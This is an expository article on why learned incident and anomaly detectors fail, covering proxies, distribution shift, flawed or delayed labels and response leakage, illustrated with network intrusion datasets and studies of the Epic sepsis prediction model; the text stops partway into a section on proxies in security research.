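# Proxy failure and distribution shift in learned incident and anomaly detectors

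## What incident detectors learn and how future incidents differ

An incident detector is a learned model that gives each event in a stream a score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. The events may be network connections, computer programs, log lines from a data centre, photographs of parts on a production line, heart recordings or the outputs of a language model. An incident is an event the detector is meant to catch, such as an attack, an outage, a medical emergency or misbehaviour by an AI system. People train detectors on records of past events and use them on future ones. A detector can do very well on the records and badly on later events, either because it learned something that merely accompanied past incidents or because the later incidents are of a different kind.

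### Three designs

The most direct design is a classifier trained on events with incident labels, which mark each event as an incident or as normal. Training adjusts the model until its scores separate the two groups. A classifier can learn quite subtle differences between known incidents and normal events, but its training does not determine how it should score an event unlike both. It may therefore classify a novel incident, meaning one of a kind absent from the training data, as either an incident or normal, depending on which side of the boundary the event's features happen to fall.

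Other builders train a model only on normal events and flag whatever departs from it. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the predominant approach, because labelled anomalies often do not exist and, where they do, seldom cover all the ways an event can be anomalous. Let p(x) be the probability density of normal events at the point x. The detector flags events for which p(x) ≤ τ, where τ is a small threshold. Because p is unknown in practice, methods estimate it or use a substitute. For example, an autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each event and then reconstructs it. After training on normal events, it should reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error is used as the anomaly score.

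The approach assumes that normal events crowd into a small region and that incidents fall outside it, but it flags rare events of every kind. In Ruff and colleagues' example of a model of cats, a dog is an anomaly from another source, a LaPerm is a rare but genuine cat, and a newly bred variety is a change in what cats there are. The methods for finding all three are essentially the same, so an operator who wants alerts only about incidents will also get them about rare but normal events.

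Builders can combine the two designs in several ways. They can fit a model of normal events and adjust it with a few labelled incidents, or run a classifier alongside a model of normal events and combine their scores. A more modest option is to keep the classifier but also flag events that it labels normal with low confidence.

### Scores, thresholds and counts

Detectors of every design output a score, and a threshold determines which scores trigger alerts. Suppose a detector processes 10,000 events, of which 100 are incidents.

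| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Normal events | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of incidents that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of normal events that it flags, 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of alerts that are incidents, 80 of 278, or about 29%. Lowering the threshold can raise both recall and the false positive rate, but it can't reduce either.

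Computing AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, requires the scores themselves. AUC equals the probability that a random incident scores higher than a random normal event, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance. The counts above are compatible with any AUC from 0.784 to 0.996, depending on how the scores are distributed on either side of the threshold. A detector with an AUC above 0.9 may also catch hardly any incidents at a threshold that keeps false alarms manageable for its operators.

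### Proxies, and three things that can fail

A proxy is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being part of what makes an event an incident. In the textbook example, a model learns to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Waterbirds usually appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land, so the model can score well by using only the background, but it then fails on a landbird photographed at a lake. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses this example to separate two origins of proxies. Some reflect a real association. Waterbirds live near water, so a larger and fairer sample of photographs would still contain it. Others result from how the data was collected. If one photographer had taken all the waterbird pictures and signed them, the signature would predict the label only for that reason. Whether a feature is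 a proxy also depends on the task. Water is not a proxy when the model is meant to classify habitats, because it is part of what defines them.

*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (Atif and Ali, 2026) describes a signature proxy in a public network security dataset from the University of New South Wales. Every internet packet carries a time-to-live, a counter that the sender's operating system sets to a default (commonly 64 on Linux and 128 on Windows) and that drops by one at each hop. Its value shows roughly what sort of machine sent the packet and how far away that machine was. In this dataset, different machines generated the attacks and the normal traffic, so the counter could reveal the label even though it carries no information about what an attack does.

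Detectors trained on the dataset reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.997 on traffic from the same network. With the time-to-live features removed, the detector still missed 97% of attacks on a second network, and removing packet lengths as well made detection there slightly worse. The share of missed attacks fell to 13% only when Atif and Ali also removed three features describing connection settings. The reported F1 was then 0.81 on equal numbers of attacks and normal flows, which implies a false positive rate of about 27%. F1 on the original network barely changed as features were removed. The two datasets have few attack types in common, so the poor detection on the second network reflects both proxy failure (the loss of detection when a proxy no longer accompanies incidents) and the novelty of the attacks, and the figures do not separate the two.

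Between an incident and a favourable evaluation stand three links, any of which can break while the others hold:

- **The label as a record of the incident.** An intrusion that nobody noticed sits in the training data as normal traffic. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, had to work from a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017, a much-used collection of network traffic with staged attacks, because earlier researchers had found systematic labelling errors in the original.
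- **The learned feature as a sign of the label.** The labels in the time-to-live case may all have been right. The feature predicted them for a reason that ended at the edge of the dataset.
- **The test score as a forecast of future detection.** A random split divides the data into training and test sets by chance. In Zaro's data it put near-identical flows from the same attack session on both sides, and all four classifiers duly caught at least 99.9% of the test attacks. Zaro calls these figures a ceiling and declines to read them as an estimate of performance in the field.

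The repairs differ accordingly. Correcting labels does nothing about a proxy, and removing a proxy does not make a random split resemble next year.

### How later data can differ

Distribution shift is any difference between the probabilities that produced the training data and those that produce later data. Let x stand for the features of an event and y for whether it is normal or an incident. The joint distribution then factors as

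P(x, y) = P(y) P(x | y).

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) recommends factoring the joint distribution as P(x | y) P(y) when the class causes the features, as a disease causes its symptoms. Most incident detection fits this case; for example, a failing disk produces log entries. When the features determine the class, the paper uses P(y | x) P(x). It puts credit card fraud in this second group because the user's behaviour determines whether there was fraud. Both factorisations are always mathematically valid, but the choice between them expresses which part one expects to stay the same when the other changes.

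The first form has three parts that can change: the base rate P(incident), the normal events P(x | normal) and the incidents P(x | incident). A normality shift is a change in normal events, as when a software update alters the wording of routine logs. An incident shift is a change in the incidents. The detector trains on a label ℓ that may differ from y, so the rule by which people label incidents needs a further term, P(ℓ | x, y). This rule changes when, for example, a hospital lowers its threshold for recording an emergency, even though the patients are the same as before.

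For a detector with a fixed threshold, each change has its own signature:

| What changes | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of incidents | stays | stays | changes |
| Normal events | stays | can change | can change |
| Incidents | can change | stays | can change |
| Labelling rule | only the measured value can change | only the measured value can change | only the measured value can change |

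Recall depends only on the incidents and the false positive rate only on normal events, so a steady false positive rate is not evidence that recall has stayed steady. Precision depends on both kinds of event and on the base rate. Zaro's data contain a small normality shift. Three classifiers with thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate on the earlier traffic flagged between 1.4% and 1.6% of the later normal flows, even though the captures spanned only five days.

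Terms for these shifts vary in the literature. For problems in which y causes x, Moreno-Torres and colleagues call a change in P(y) alone prior probability shift, and a change in P(x | y) with P(y) constant concept shift, which others call concept drift. They use covariate shift for problems in which x causes y, when P(x) changes and P(y | x) does not. They leave out cases in which both distributions change at once because they consider them rarer and too hard to solve. The claim that such cases are rarer is doubtful for incident detectors, because a single software release can change the normal logs, introduce new faults and make faults more common.

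A detector can also face an incident shift on its first day of use, even if its environment has not changed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues distinguish changing environments from sample selection bias, in which the collection or labelling of the training data favoured some cases. Incident records are prone to this bias because they contain only the incidents that somebody noticed.

### Incidents as a mixture of kinds

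P(x | incident) is seldom one compact distribution. Incidents come in kinds, groups with the same cause or method, such as one malware family or one type of disk fault. If kind k makes up a share w_k of incidents and has the distribution P_k, then

P(x | incident) = w_1 P_1(x) + w_2 P_2(x) + … + w_K P_K(x), with the weights summing to one.

If a detector catches a share r_k of the incidents of kind k, and that kind makes up a share w_k of all incidents, then the detector's overall recall is the weighted average w_1 r_1 + … + w_K r_K. The weights depend on the mix of incidents in the test set or in the world, not on the detector.

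Zaro's results show how much average recall can depend on the weight given to each attack family. In a group hold-out test, Zaro retrained the classifiers six times, each time leaving one attack family out of the training data, and measured recall on that family at a false positive rate of 1%. XGBoost, which builds many decision trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the previous ones, caught 98% of flows from unseen denial-of-service attacks and all flows from unseen distributed denial-of-service attacks. It caught only 10% of flows from unseen port scans and 4% from unseen password-guessing attacks. Its average recall was 40% when each family counted equally and 70% when each flow counted equally, which gives more weight to the two plentiful denial-of-service families. Which average is more relevant to a given network depends on the attacks it faces.

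Three things can happen to the mixture over time. The weights can move from w_k to w′_k, a known kind can change form, so that r_k becomes r′_k, and new kinds can appear. If novel incidents come to make up a share ε of the total and the detector catches a share q of them, recall becomes

(1 − ε)(w′_1 r′_1 + … + w′_K r′_K) + ε q.

An operator can estimate the r_k through ordinary testing and may have a view about the weights. The operator can estimate ε and q only by analogy with the past.

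### No detector covers every novel incident

A detector's recall on future incidents can fall to zero unless it flags every possible event, which would make its false positive rate 100%. Any other detector leaves some events unflagged, and future incidents could consist entirely of those events. The size of the training set and the architecture of the model affect which events go unflagged, but the argument holds whichever they are. A less contrived case is a new kind of incident that produces the same distribution of features as normal events. Recall then equals the false positive rate at every threshold, and the AUC is 0.5.

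More generally, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that no method can guarantee better than chance performance without assumptions about which unfamiliar distributions are relevant. They were studying models that estimate the density of images, which sometimes assigned higher density to images from outside the training distribution than to images from within it. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) shows that one obstacle is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar data. Where such overlap is possible, no learner with a non-trivial set of models to choose from succeeds across all possible distributions.

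Impossibility theorems for out-of-distribution detection concern the worst case and do not predict that detectors will fail. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that the task is often learnable in a weaker, non-uniform sense. Uniform learnability requires one amount of data that suffices for every distribution under consideration, while non-uniform learnability lets the required amount vary from case to case. The paper suggests this as a possible reason why OOD detection works in practice despite the theorems. The theorems do rule out the unqualified claim that a detector can detect novel incidents. A claim has to name the future incidents it covers, such as new variants of known malware families on office computers over the next six months, so that evidence can count for or against it.

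An attack can be "novel" because it exploits a new vulnerability or because it behaves in a new way. Security researchers often advertise detectors of zero-day attacks, which exploit a vulnerability that the vendor has not yet disclosed or repaired, but many learned detectors look for novel behaviour. Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju (2026), in *Zero Day Attacks*, reviewed 42 documented zero-day incidents and two public repositories holding 380 and 892 records, and found that the novelty lay in the vulnerability. This finding is partly built into the sources, because both repositories admit only attacks that exploited an undisclosed vulnerability, but the distinction still holds. An intruder who enters through an unknown flaw may then behave exactly like earlier intruders, and a classifier of known behaviour may catch him. Alternatively, the exploit may leave no trace in the features that the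 detector receives, in which case no model of those features will detect it. Holding out attack families tests neither situation directly, because it tests how a detector handles new behaviour.

### Sommer and Paxson's argument, and how far it still holds

In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why learned anomaly detectors were so little used in operational network security, despite years of academic work and machine learning's success elsewhere. Their central answer was that the task suited machine learning poorly, because machine learning is good at recognising things similar to what it has already seen. A spam filter or a system for recognising printed characters trains on many examples of every class it must distinguish. Intrusion detectors were instead meant to find attacks without any examples of them, by learning what normal traffic looks like. This assumes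 a closed world, in which the training data describe normal activity so completely that anything else can be treated as an attack.

Sommer and Paxson also gave other reasons why attack detection is a difficult setting for machine learning. Normal traffic is extremely diverse, even within one network. A poor product recommendation does little harm, whereas each false alarm takes an analyst's time and a missed attack can be ruinous. When a detector flags an unusual event, the operator still has to work out whether it matters. Realistic public data are scarce, and attackers adapt. Sommer and Paxson advised applying machine learning to a narrow, well-understood target rather than abandoning it, and they suspected that learned detectors would work better for variations of known attacks than for entirely new ones.

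Zaro's experiment is a fair test of that suspicion, using modern models and a fixed false positive rate of 1%. It leaves each of the six attack families out of training in turn, and the table shows the average recall on the omitted families.

| Design | Detector | Recall on unseen families |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Random forest (many independent decision trees) | 76.2% |
| Classifier | XGBoost | 40.2% |
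| Classifier | Convolutional neural network | 25.8% |
| Classifier | Transformer neural network | 22.8% |
| Model of normal events | Isolation forest (random splits that isolate unusual events) | 10.5% |
| Model of normal events | Autoencoder | 4.6% |
| Classifier that also flags low confidence | Random forest | 67.0% |
| Classifier that also flags low confidence | XGBoost | 52.7% |

The same four classifiers caught nearly every attack from families they had trained on. All four also caught the unseen distributed denial-of-service attacks. Zaro suggests this may be because the training data still included ordinary denial-of-service attacks with similar traffic volumes. Sommer and Paxson would have predicted these results.

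The models of normal events did worst, although they are designed to detect unfamiliar events. Their AUCs were respectable, at 0.88 and 0.90. But at a false positive rate of 1%, they detect an attack only if it looks stranger than about 99% of normal traffic, and normal traffic has a long tail of odd, harmless flows. The 2010 point about diversity still applies almost unchanged. The low-confidence rule is weaker evidence about mixtures, because at this threshold it caught exactly the same share of attacks as a score of one minus the probability of the normal class.

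However, classifiers can catch some novel attacks, evidently because these are close enough to old ones. On a second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the random forest averaged 83% detection on unseen families and XGBoost 71%, and both missed mainly port scans and web attacks. Detection can also vary with the random seed alone. On the first dataset, the random forest caught more than 80% of unseen port scans in two training runs and about a quarter in the other three, which differed only in their seeds. Two of the six families were also very small (32 test flows per run for web attacks), both datasets hold staged attacks, and stronger models of normal events exist than the two that Zaro tried.

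Sommer and Paxson's argument about networks also applies to other fields to the extent that normal events there are varied and errors have serious consequences. Ruff and colleagues note that in biomedical data, the differences between healthy people are often as large as those between healthy and sick people, or larger. A camera over a production line that makes one part under constant lighting is much closer to a closed world, at least until the lighting changes.

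## Checking what the incident labels record

Every recall figure quoted so far counts only labelled incidents. Before training or testing a detector, anyone who builds or buys one should therefore find out who or what created each label, when, and under which definition. In a data centre, a monitoring rule may have labelled one outage the moment a server stopped responding, while an engineer labelled another three weeks later after reading the logs. Some labels depend on a judgement that nobody can check against the record, such as whether a language model that made a false statement was lying.

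Dates matter because labels arrive late. If a fifth of outages are labeled more than a month after they occur, at least a fifth of those in the latest month of data will still look like normal events. That month is best left out until its outages have been labeled.

The definition can also change the result considerably, even with the same data and detector. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and American hospitals use several computable definitions of it. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three of these definitions to the same 198,494 hospital encounters and tested one detector against each.

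| Definition | Main use | Cases | Median time from arrival to onset | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 4.1 hours | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 1.7 hours | 0.85 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 5.8 hours | 0.94 |

The detector had trained on Sepsis-3 labels from the same hospitals, yet it separated SEP-1 cases best.

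### Incidents without a label

Suppose 100 incidents occurred and an old rule caught 60 of them. Only those 60 were labelled as incidents, and the other 40 remain in the data as normal events. A new detector catches 57 of the 60 and 4 of the 40. Its measured recall is 57 out of 60, or 95%, but its real recall is 61 out of 100, or 61%. The evaluation also counts the 4 extra catches as false positives.

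Real recall is again a weighted average, here of the recall r_L on labelled incidents, which make up a share s of the total, and the recall r_U on unlabelled ones:

real recall = s r_L + (1 − s) r_U.

Measured recall is r_L alone. It equals true recall only if r_L = r_U, which requires that an incident's chance of being labeled is unrelated to how easily the detector finds it. This is unlikely when a rule supplied the labels. The new detector learns to find what the rule found, and training on the other 40 incidents as normal events pushes their scores down. The problem can get worse once people use the detector's own alerts to choose which events to examine.

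Selection can also reverse a comparison between detectors. Another detector that catches 54 of the 60 labelled incidents and 30 of the other 40 has a measured recall of 90% and a real recall of 84%. A team that chose between the two by measured recall would pick the one with much lower real recall.

Some incidents have no chance of being labelled. A rule that watches for crashed servers will never label silent data corruption, so collecting more labels from that rule does not help. If the team knows only that 60% of incidents have labels, and the detector's recall on those is 95%, its real recall could be anywhere from 57% to 97%. Calculating even this range requires knowing what share of incidents went unlabelled.

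### Estimating the missing incidents from two channels

Two separate reporting channels make it possible to estimate how many incidents both missed. Suppose the rule found 60 incidents, users reported 30, and 18 appear in both lists. The rule caught 18 of the 30 user-reported incidents, or 60%. If it caught the same share of all incidents, the total is about 60 / 0.6 = 100. The two lists together contain 60 + 30 − 18 = 72 different incidents, so about 28 are in neither. Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations.

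With only 18 incidents in common, sampling error alone gives the estimate a range of roughly 75 to 120. The estimate also rises if an analyst fails to see that a user's complaint and an automatic alarm concern the same outage, because the missed match reduces the overlap.

A bigger difficulty is that the calculation assumes the channels are independent, meaning that a report from one makes a report from the other neither more nor less likely. Severe incidents usually attract both. Consider 200 real incidents, half of them severe, with the channels independent within each half:

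| | Real incidents | Found by rule | Reported by users | In both lists | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 100 | 90 | 50 | 45 | 100 |
| Mild | 100 | 30 | 10 | 3 | 100 |
| Pooled | 200 | 120 | 60 | 48 | 150 |

Pooling severe and mild incidents gives an estimate of 120 × 60 / 48 = 150, which misses a quarter of the incidents. Estimating the two groups separately removes the bias here, but only because severity accounts for all of the dependence and somebody recorded it. Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If users stop reporting outages that already appear on a status page, for example, the overlap falls and the estimate rises. A third channel can help reveal such patterns, but incidents that no channel could have noticed will still be missing from the estimate, however many channels are added.

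The builder can also use the second channel to test the new detector. In the first example, users reported 12 incidents that the rule missed. If the detector caught 95% of the rule's incidents but only one of these 12, that would show it had learned to reproduce the rule's labels rather than to detect incidents in general.

### Random audits of events without alerts

A more direct check is to have experts examine a random sample of the events that raised no alert. Unlike a second channel, this audit can find incidents that nobody noticed at the time. But if the stored record of an event contains no trace of the incident, the experts will also label it normal. They should review events without seeing the detector's score, which could sway them.

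The drawback is that an audit must review many events, because missed incidents are rare among events without alerts. In the earlier example of 10,000 events, the detector caught 80 incidents and missed 20, which lay among 9,722 unflagged events. A random audit of 500 unflagged events would find about one incident on average, and none about 35% of the time. Finding none would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with as many as 56 missed incidents, which would mean a recall of 59%.

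Auditors can learn more from the same effort by sampling unevenly. They might review half of the 722 unflagged events with the highest scores and one in thirty of the other 9,000, then estimate the totals by multiplying the incidents found in the first group by 2 and those in the second by 30. Most reviews in the low-scoring group will find nothing, but auditors still need to do some because a novel incident may score as low as any normal event.

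Dutta and colleagues confirmed their database queries and sepsis definitions by reviewing 35 random patient records. If they drew these from all encounters, only about one would have been a Sepsis-3 case. Such a review can catch a faulty query, but it is far too small to estimate how many cases of sepsis the definition misses.

### Features that record the response

Response leakage occurs when a detector's features record that people already suspect the incident. An engineer who suspects a failing disk may turn on detailed logging, restart a service or open a ticket, and each action leaves a trace in the data. A detector can then reach high recall by detecting the engineer's actions, even if it has learned little about disks.

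Many tests for proxies will not reveal that a detector relies on engineers' responses to incidents, such as restarting services. Engineers will go on restarting services next year and at other companies, so the detector may well score just as highly on later data or at another site, even though its alerts come too late to tell anyone anything new. To detect this problem, the builder needs the time of the first response to each incident and should score the detector only on predictions made before then. The same cut-off should apply to normal cases in which somebody responded to a false suspicion, since otherwise the test treats the two groups differently.

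### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, an American vendor of electronic health records, supplied a sepsis detector to hundreds of hospitals, and several research groups have since tested it. The first version was a penalised logistic regression, a weighted sum of features with a penalty on large weights. Its features included antibiotics, and it gave each inpatient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and set the onset of sepsis as the time the clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The label therefore recorded that a clinician had recognised sepsis, and the antibiotics feature in effect recorded the same thing.

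*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested this version on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan, using a definition of sepsis closer to those of the federal health agencies. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations. The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations. About 12% of the flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

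Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. The company objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to assess many patients, and had not done the tuning needed before use. It added that the model would probably have identified those 183 patients, whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The objection about the threshold is partly valid for the alert counts, although the researchers' threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range. It does not apply to the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

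Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then examined how much of the model's performance came from scores produced after clinicians had acted. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at the same centre, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as signs that clinicians suspected sepsis. For each hospitalisation, they kept the highest score within the permitted period.

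| Predictions included | AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any sign of recognition | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Random alerts would also achieve a precision of about 5%, since 4.9% of hospitalisations involve sepsis. In 85% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, a clinician had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria, so the middle row isn't a fair test of early warning. Counting only predictions made before the blood culture gave an AUC of 0.53, while counting only those made before fluids gave 0.61. Clinicians may order a blood culture because they strongly suspect sepsis.

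Response leakage explains only part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47. Earlier predictions also draw on less data, as patients had a median of 22 clinical orders on record at the first sign of recognition, against 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Roughly, sparser and earlier data explain about 0.09 of the fall and reliance on clinicians' orders explains the other 0.06, though the two effects may not simply add together. Whatever the cause, at this one centre the first version could not identify patients with sepsis before their clinicians did.

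In response to this study, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had used the same model in different workflows, and had reported giving antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner and 44% lower odds of death from sepsis. Dutta and colleagues doubt the mortality figure, which came from a before-and-after study that identified patients by billing codes. If staff look harder for sepsis after the alerts are introduced, they record more mild cases, and the death rate among recorded cases falls even if nobody's care improves.

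The evidence on treatment times is mixed. MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, reported that emergency patients whose clinicians saw the warnings got antibiotics sooner, and had more days alive and out of hospital, than patients who received usual care. Kamran and colleagues cite another evaluation that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. An alert may prompt a clinician who already suspects sepsis to treat it sooner, so faster treatment would not contradict the AUC of 0.47.

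### What the second version changed

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses an ensemble of decision trees, of the same type as XGBoost, trained on Sepsis-3 labels, and each hospital can retrain it on local records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested locally tuned copies on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Counting only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture lowered the range to 0.80 to 0.90. Without that cut-off, the first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same encounters.

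Dutta and colleagues likewise found little or no drop in performance when they cut off predictions at the order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But cutting them off at the first lactate order lowered the AUC for Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75, which fits poorly with their conclusion that performance before clinical recognition did not fall significantly. Response leakage seems to be a much smaller problem in the second version than in the first, but the lactate result is a reason to test for it locally.

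The labels still depend on which patients clinicians suspected of having sepsis, because Sepsis-3 counts an infection as suspected only if a clinician orders a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected is therefore labeled as not having sepsis in both training and testing. Cutting off predictions at the first order doesn't correct this. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that live alerts may have prompted some of the orders that define a case. They respond to the second concern by noting that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch and that the same hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version. Dutta and colleagues kept alerts from influencing orders by hiding the scores from clinicians.

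Other patients had a label but were left out of the test. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour when a patient has no blood count yet, so Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour. These patients made up 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. The researchers then set each system's threshold to give 60% recall among the remaining cases. Counting the excluded cases as missed lowers recall to between 42% and 54%.

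Results also depend on whether a label applies to a whole hospital stay or to a moment within it. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version, without local training, on 31,951 hospitalisations. They obtained an AUC of 0.86 when each hospitalisation counted once. For patients with sepsis they used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. When they instead checked each hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight, the average AUC was 0.62 and precision fell from 14.5% to about 4%. The gap is not always so wide, as Dutta and colleagues still found an AUC of 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours of a prediction, using a locally trained copy.

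### When an incident begins

A recorded start time is also a label, and it can be wrong by enough to change whether a warning counts as early. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, gave 153 clinicians at three medical centres written descriptions drawn from eight real cases of sepsis. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours). The study used only eight cases, and clinicians may be readier to treat on paper than on a ward. Still, a detector that warns three hours before the labelled onset would count as early in the test, but on this average its warning would come four hours after clinicians would have started antibiotics.

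Training can build the delay into the model. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* describes the labels in a public benchmark, the PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge of 2019. The benchmark estimates onset in retrospect from criteria modelled on Sepsis-3. Its labels turn positive six hours before the estimated onset, and everything earlier counts as normal. If the clinicians' average of seven hours held for these patients, treatment should have begun an hour before the first positive label, and training would penalise a model for raising the alarm then.

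The same thing happens in IT operations when the recorded start of an outage is the time someone opened a ticket. The early signs of the fault are then labelled as normal behaviour in the training data. It helps to store four timestamps for each incident: the earliest trace in the data, the first suspicion, the first response, and when the event met the definition of an incident. Builders can then exclude the uncertain period before the recorded onset from training, and measure how early an alert comes relative to the first suspicion.

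### Questions for the label owner

The label owner is whoever maintains the incident records. A builder should get answers to these questions before training, and a buyer should ask the vendor for them.

- Which person, rule or tool created each label, and can you separate the labels by source?
- What definition was in force, and did it change during the period that the data cover?
- How long do labels usually take to arrive, and does anyone revise them afterwards?
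- What had to happen before an event could receive a label? Which incidents would never have got that far?
- Is there a second reporting channel? How many incidents appear in both, and do the people behind one see the reports of the other?
- Has anyone examined a random sample of events that raised no alert? How large was it, and what did the reviewers have in front of them?
- Which features change once somebody suspects an incident, and do you know when that first happened in each case?
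- Does the recorded start mark the first trace, the first report or the moment the event met the definition?
- Does a label apply to a single event or to a whole session, outage or hospital stay?
- Which labelled incidents did earlier evaluations leave out, and would the detector have caught them?

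## How a detector comes to rely on a proxy, and how to find out

Even with correct labels, training does not distinguish a symptom of an incident from a proxy, a feature that merely accompanied the incident. If the proxy separates incidents from normal events more cleanly than the symptom does, it will usually carry more weight in the score.

### A detector with two features

Suppose a company wants to detect failing disks from server logs. Slow reads are a real symptom and appear in 70% of past failures and 5% of normal events. Nearly all past failures happened in one old server hall, whose machines write logs in an outdated format. This format appears in 95% of past failures and 1% of normal events. It is a proxy because the log format does not affect whether a disk fails. Assume that the two features are independent within each class, so that slow reads are equally common among failures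 with either log format.

A simple detector can add up the log-likelihood ratios of the two features. For a feature with the value v, this ratio is

log [ P(v | incident) / P(v | normal) ],

which is positive when the value is more common among incidents. Slow reads add log(0.70 / 0.05) = 2.64 to the score, and their absence adds log(0.30 / 0.95) = −1.15. The outdated format adds 4.55, and its absence adds −2.99.

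| Slow reads | Outdated format | Score | Past failures | Later failures | Normal events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 7.19 | 66.5% | 0.7% | 0.05% |
| No | Yes | 3.40 | 28.5% | 0.3% | 0.95% |
| Yes | No | −0.35 | 3.5% | 69.3% | 4.95% |
| No | No | −4.14 | 1.5% | 29.7% | 94.05% |

The detector raises an alert when the score is above zero, the threshold that minimises errors if incidents and normal events are equally common. As the table shows, it then flags an event exactly when the log has the outdated format, whether or not reads are slow. On past data its recall is 95% and its false positive rate is 1%.

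Then the company replaces the disks in the old hall, and failures occur evenly across all its halls. The outdated format now appears in only 1% of failures, so recall falls to 1%. The false positive rate stays at 1%, so it doesn't reveal the drop in recall. With 100 failures in 10,000 events, total alerts would fall from 194 to 100, which could easily be mistaken for a drop in disk failures.

A test on past data would have revealed the problem. Among 1,000 past failures, about 50 lacked the outdated format, and the detector missed all of them, even though about 35 showed slow reads. These misses lower overall recall by only about 5 percentage points, so they are easy to overlook in that figure.

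Comparing detectors on past data would not have helped. A detector that used only slow reads would have had a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 5%, both worse than the combined detector's, but it would have kept those figures after the change. Slow reads still raise the combined detector's score, so its AUC falls only from 0.99 to 0.82, and a threshold of −1 would catch 70% of the later failures with a false positive rate of about 6%.

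A small difference in the training data can greatly change the detector's recall after the format changes. If the outdated format had accompanied 90% of past failures instead of 95%, slow reads alone would have raised the score to +0.35. The detector would then have flagged events with either feature, and its recall after the change would have been 70% at the same threshold of zero. Slow reads alone are enough to flag an event only if the format accompanies less than about 93% of past failures.

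The disk detector was given its two features, but a neural network has to construct its own from raw data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists several reasons why it often ends up with the proxy. Networks tend to learn the easier feature, and to rely on a proxy when the relevant features are noisier, as slow reads are here. A very large network may also memorise the few training incidents that lack the proxy instead of learning the symptom they share. Recall on such incidents would then be misleadingly high in the training data, so a builder should measure it on test data.

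### Three proxies in security research

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences. They judged that 20% of the papers had proxies, which they call spurious correlations. This may be an undercount, because when a paper did not try to explain its model's decisions, they often could not tell whether the model relied on a proxy. They then rebuilt several published systems to see how much such flaws can affect the results.

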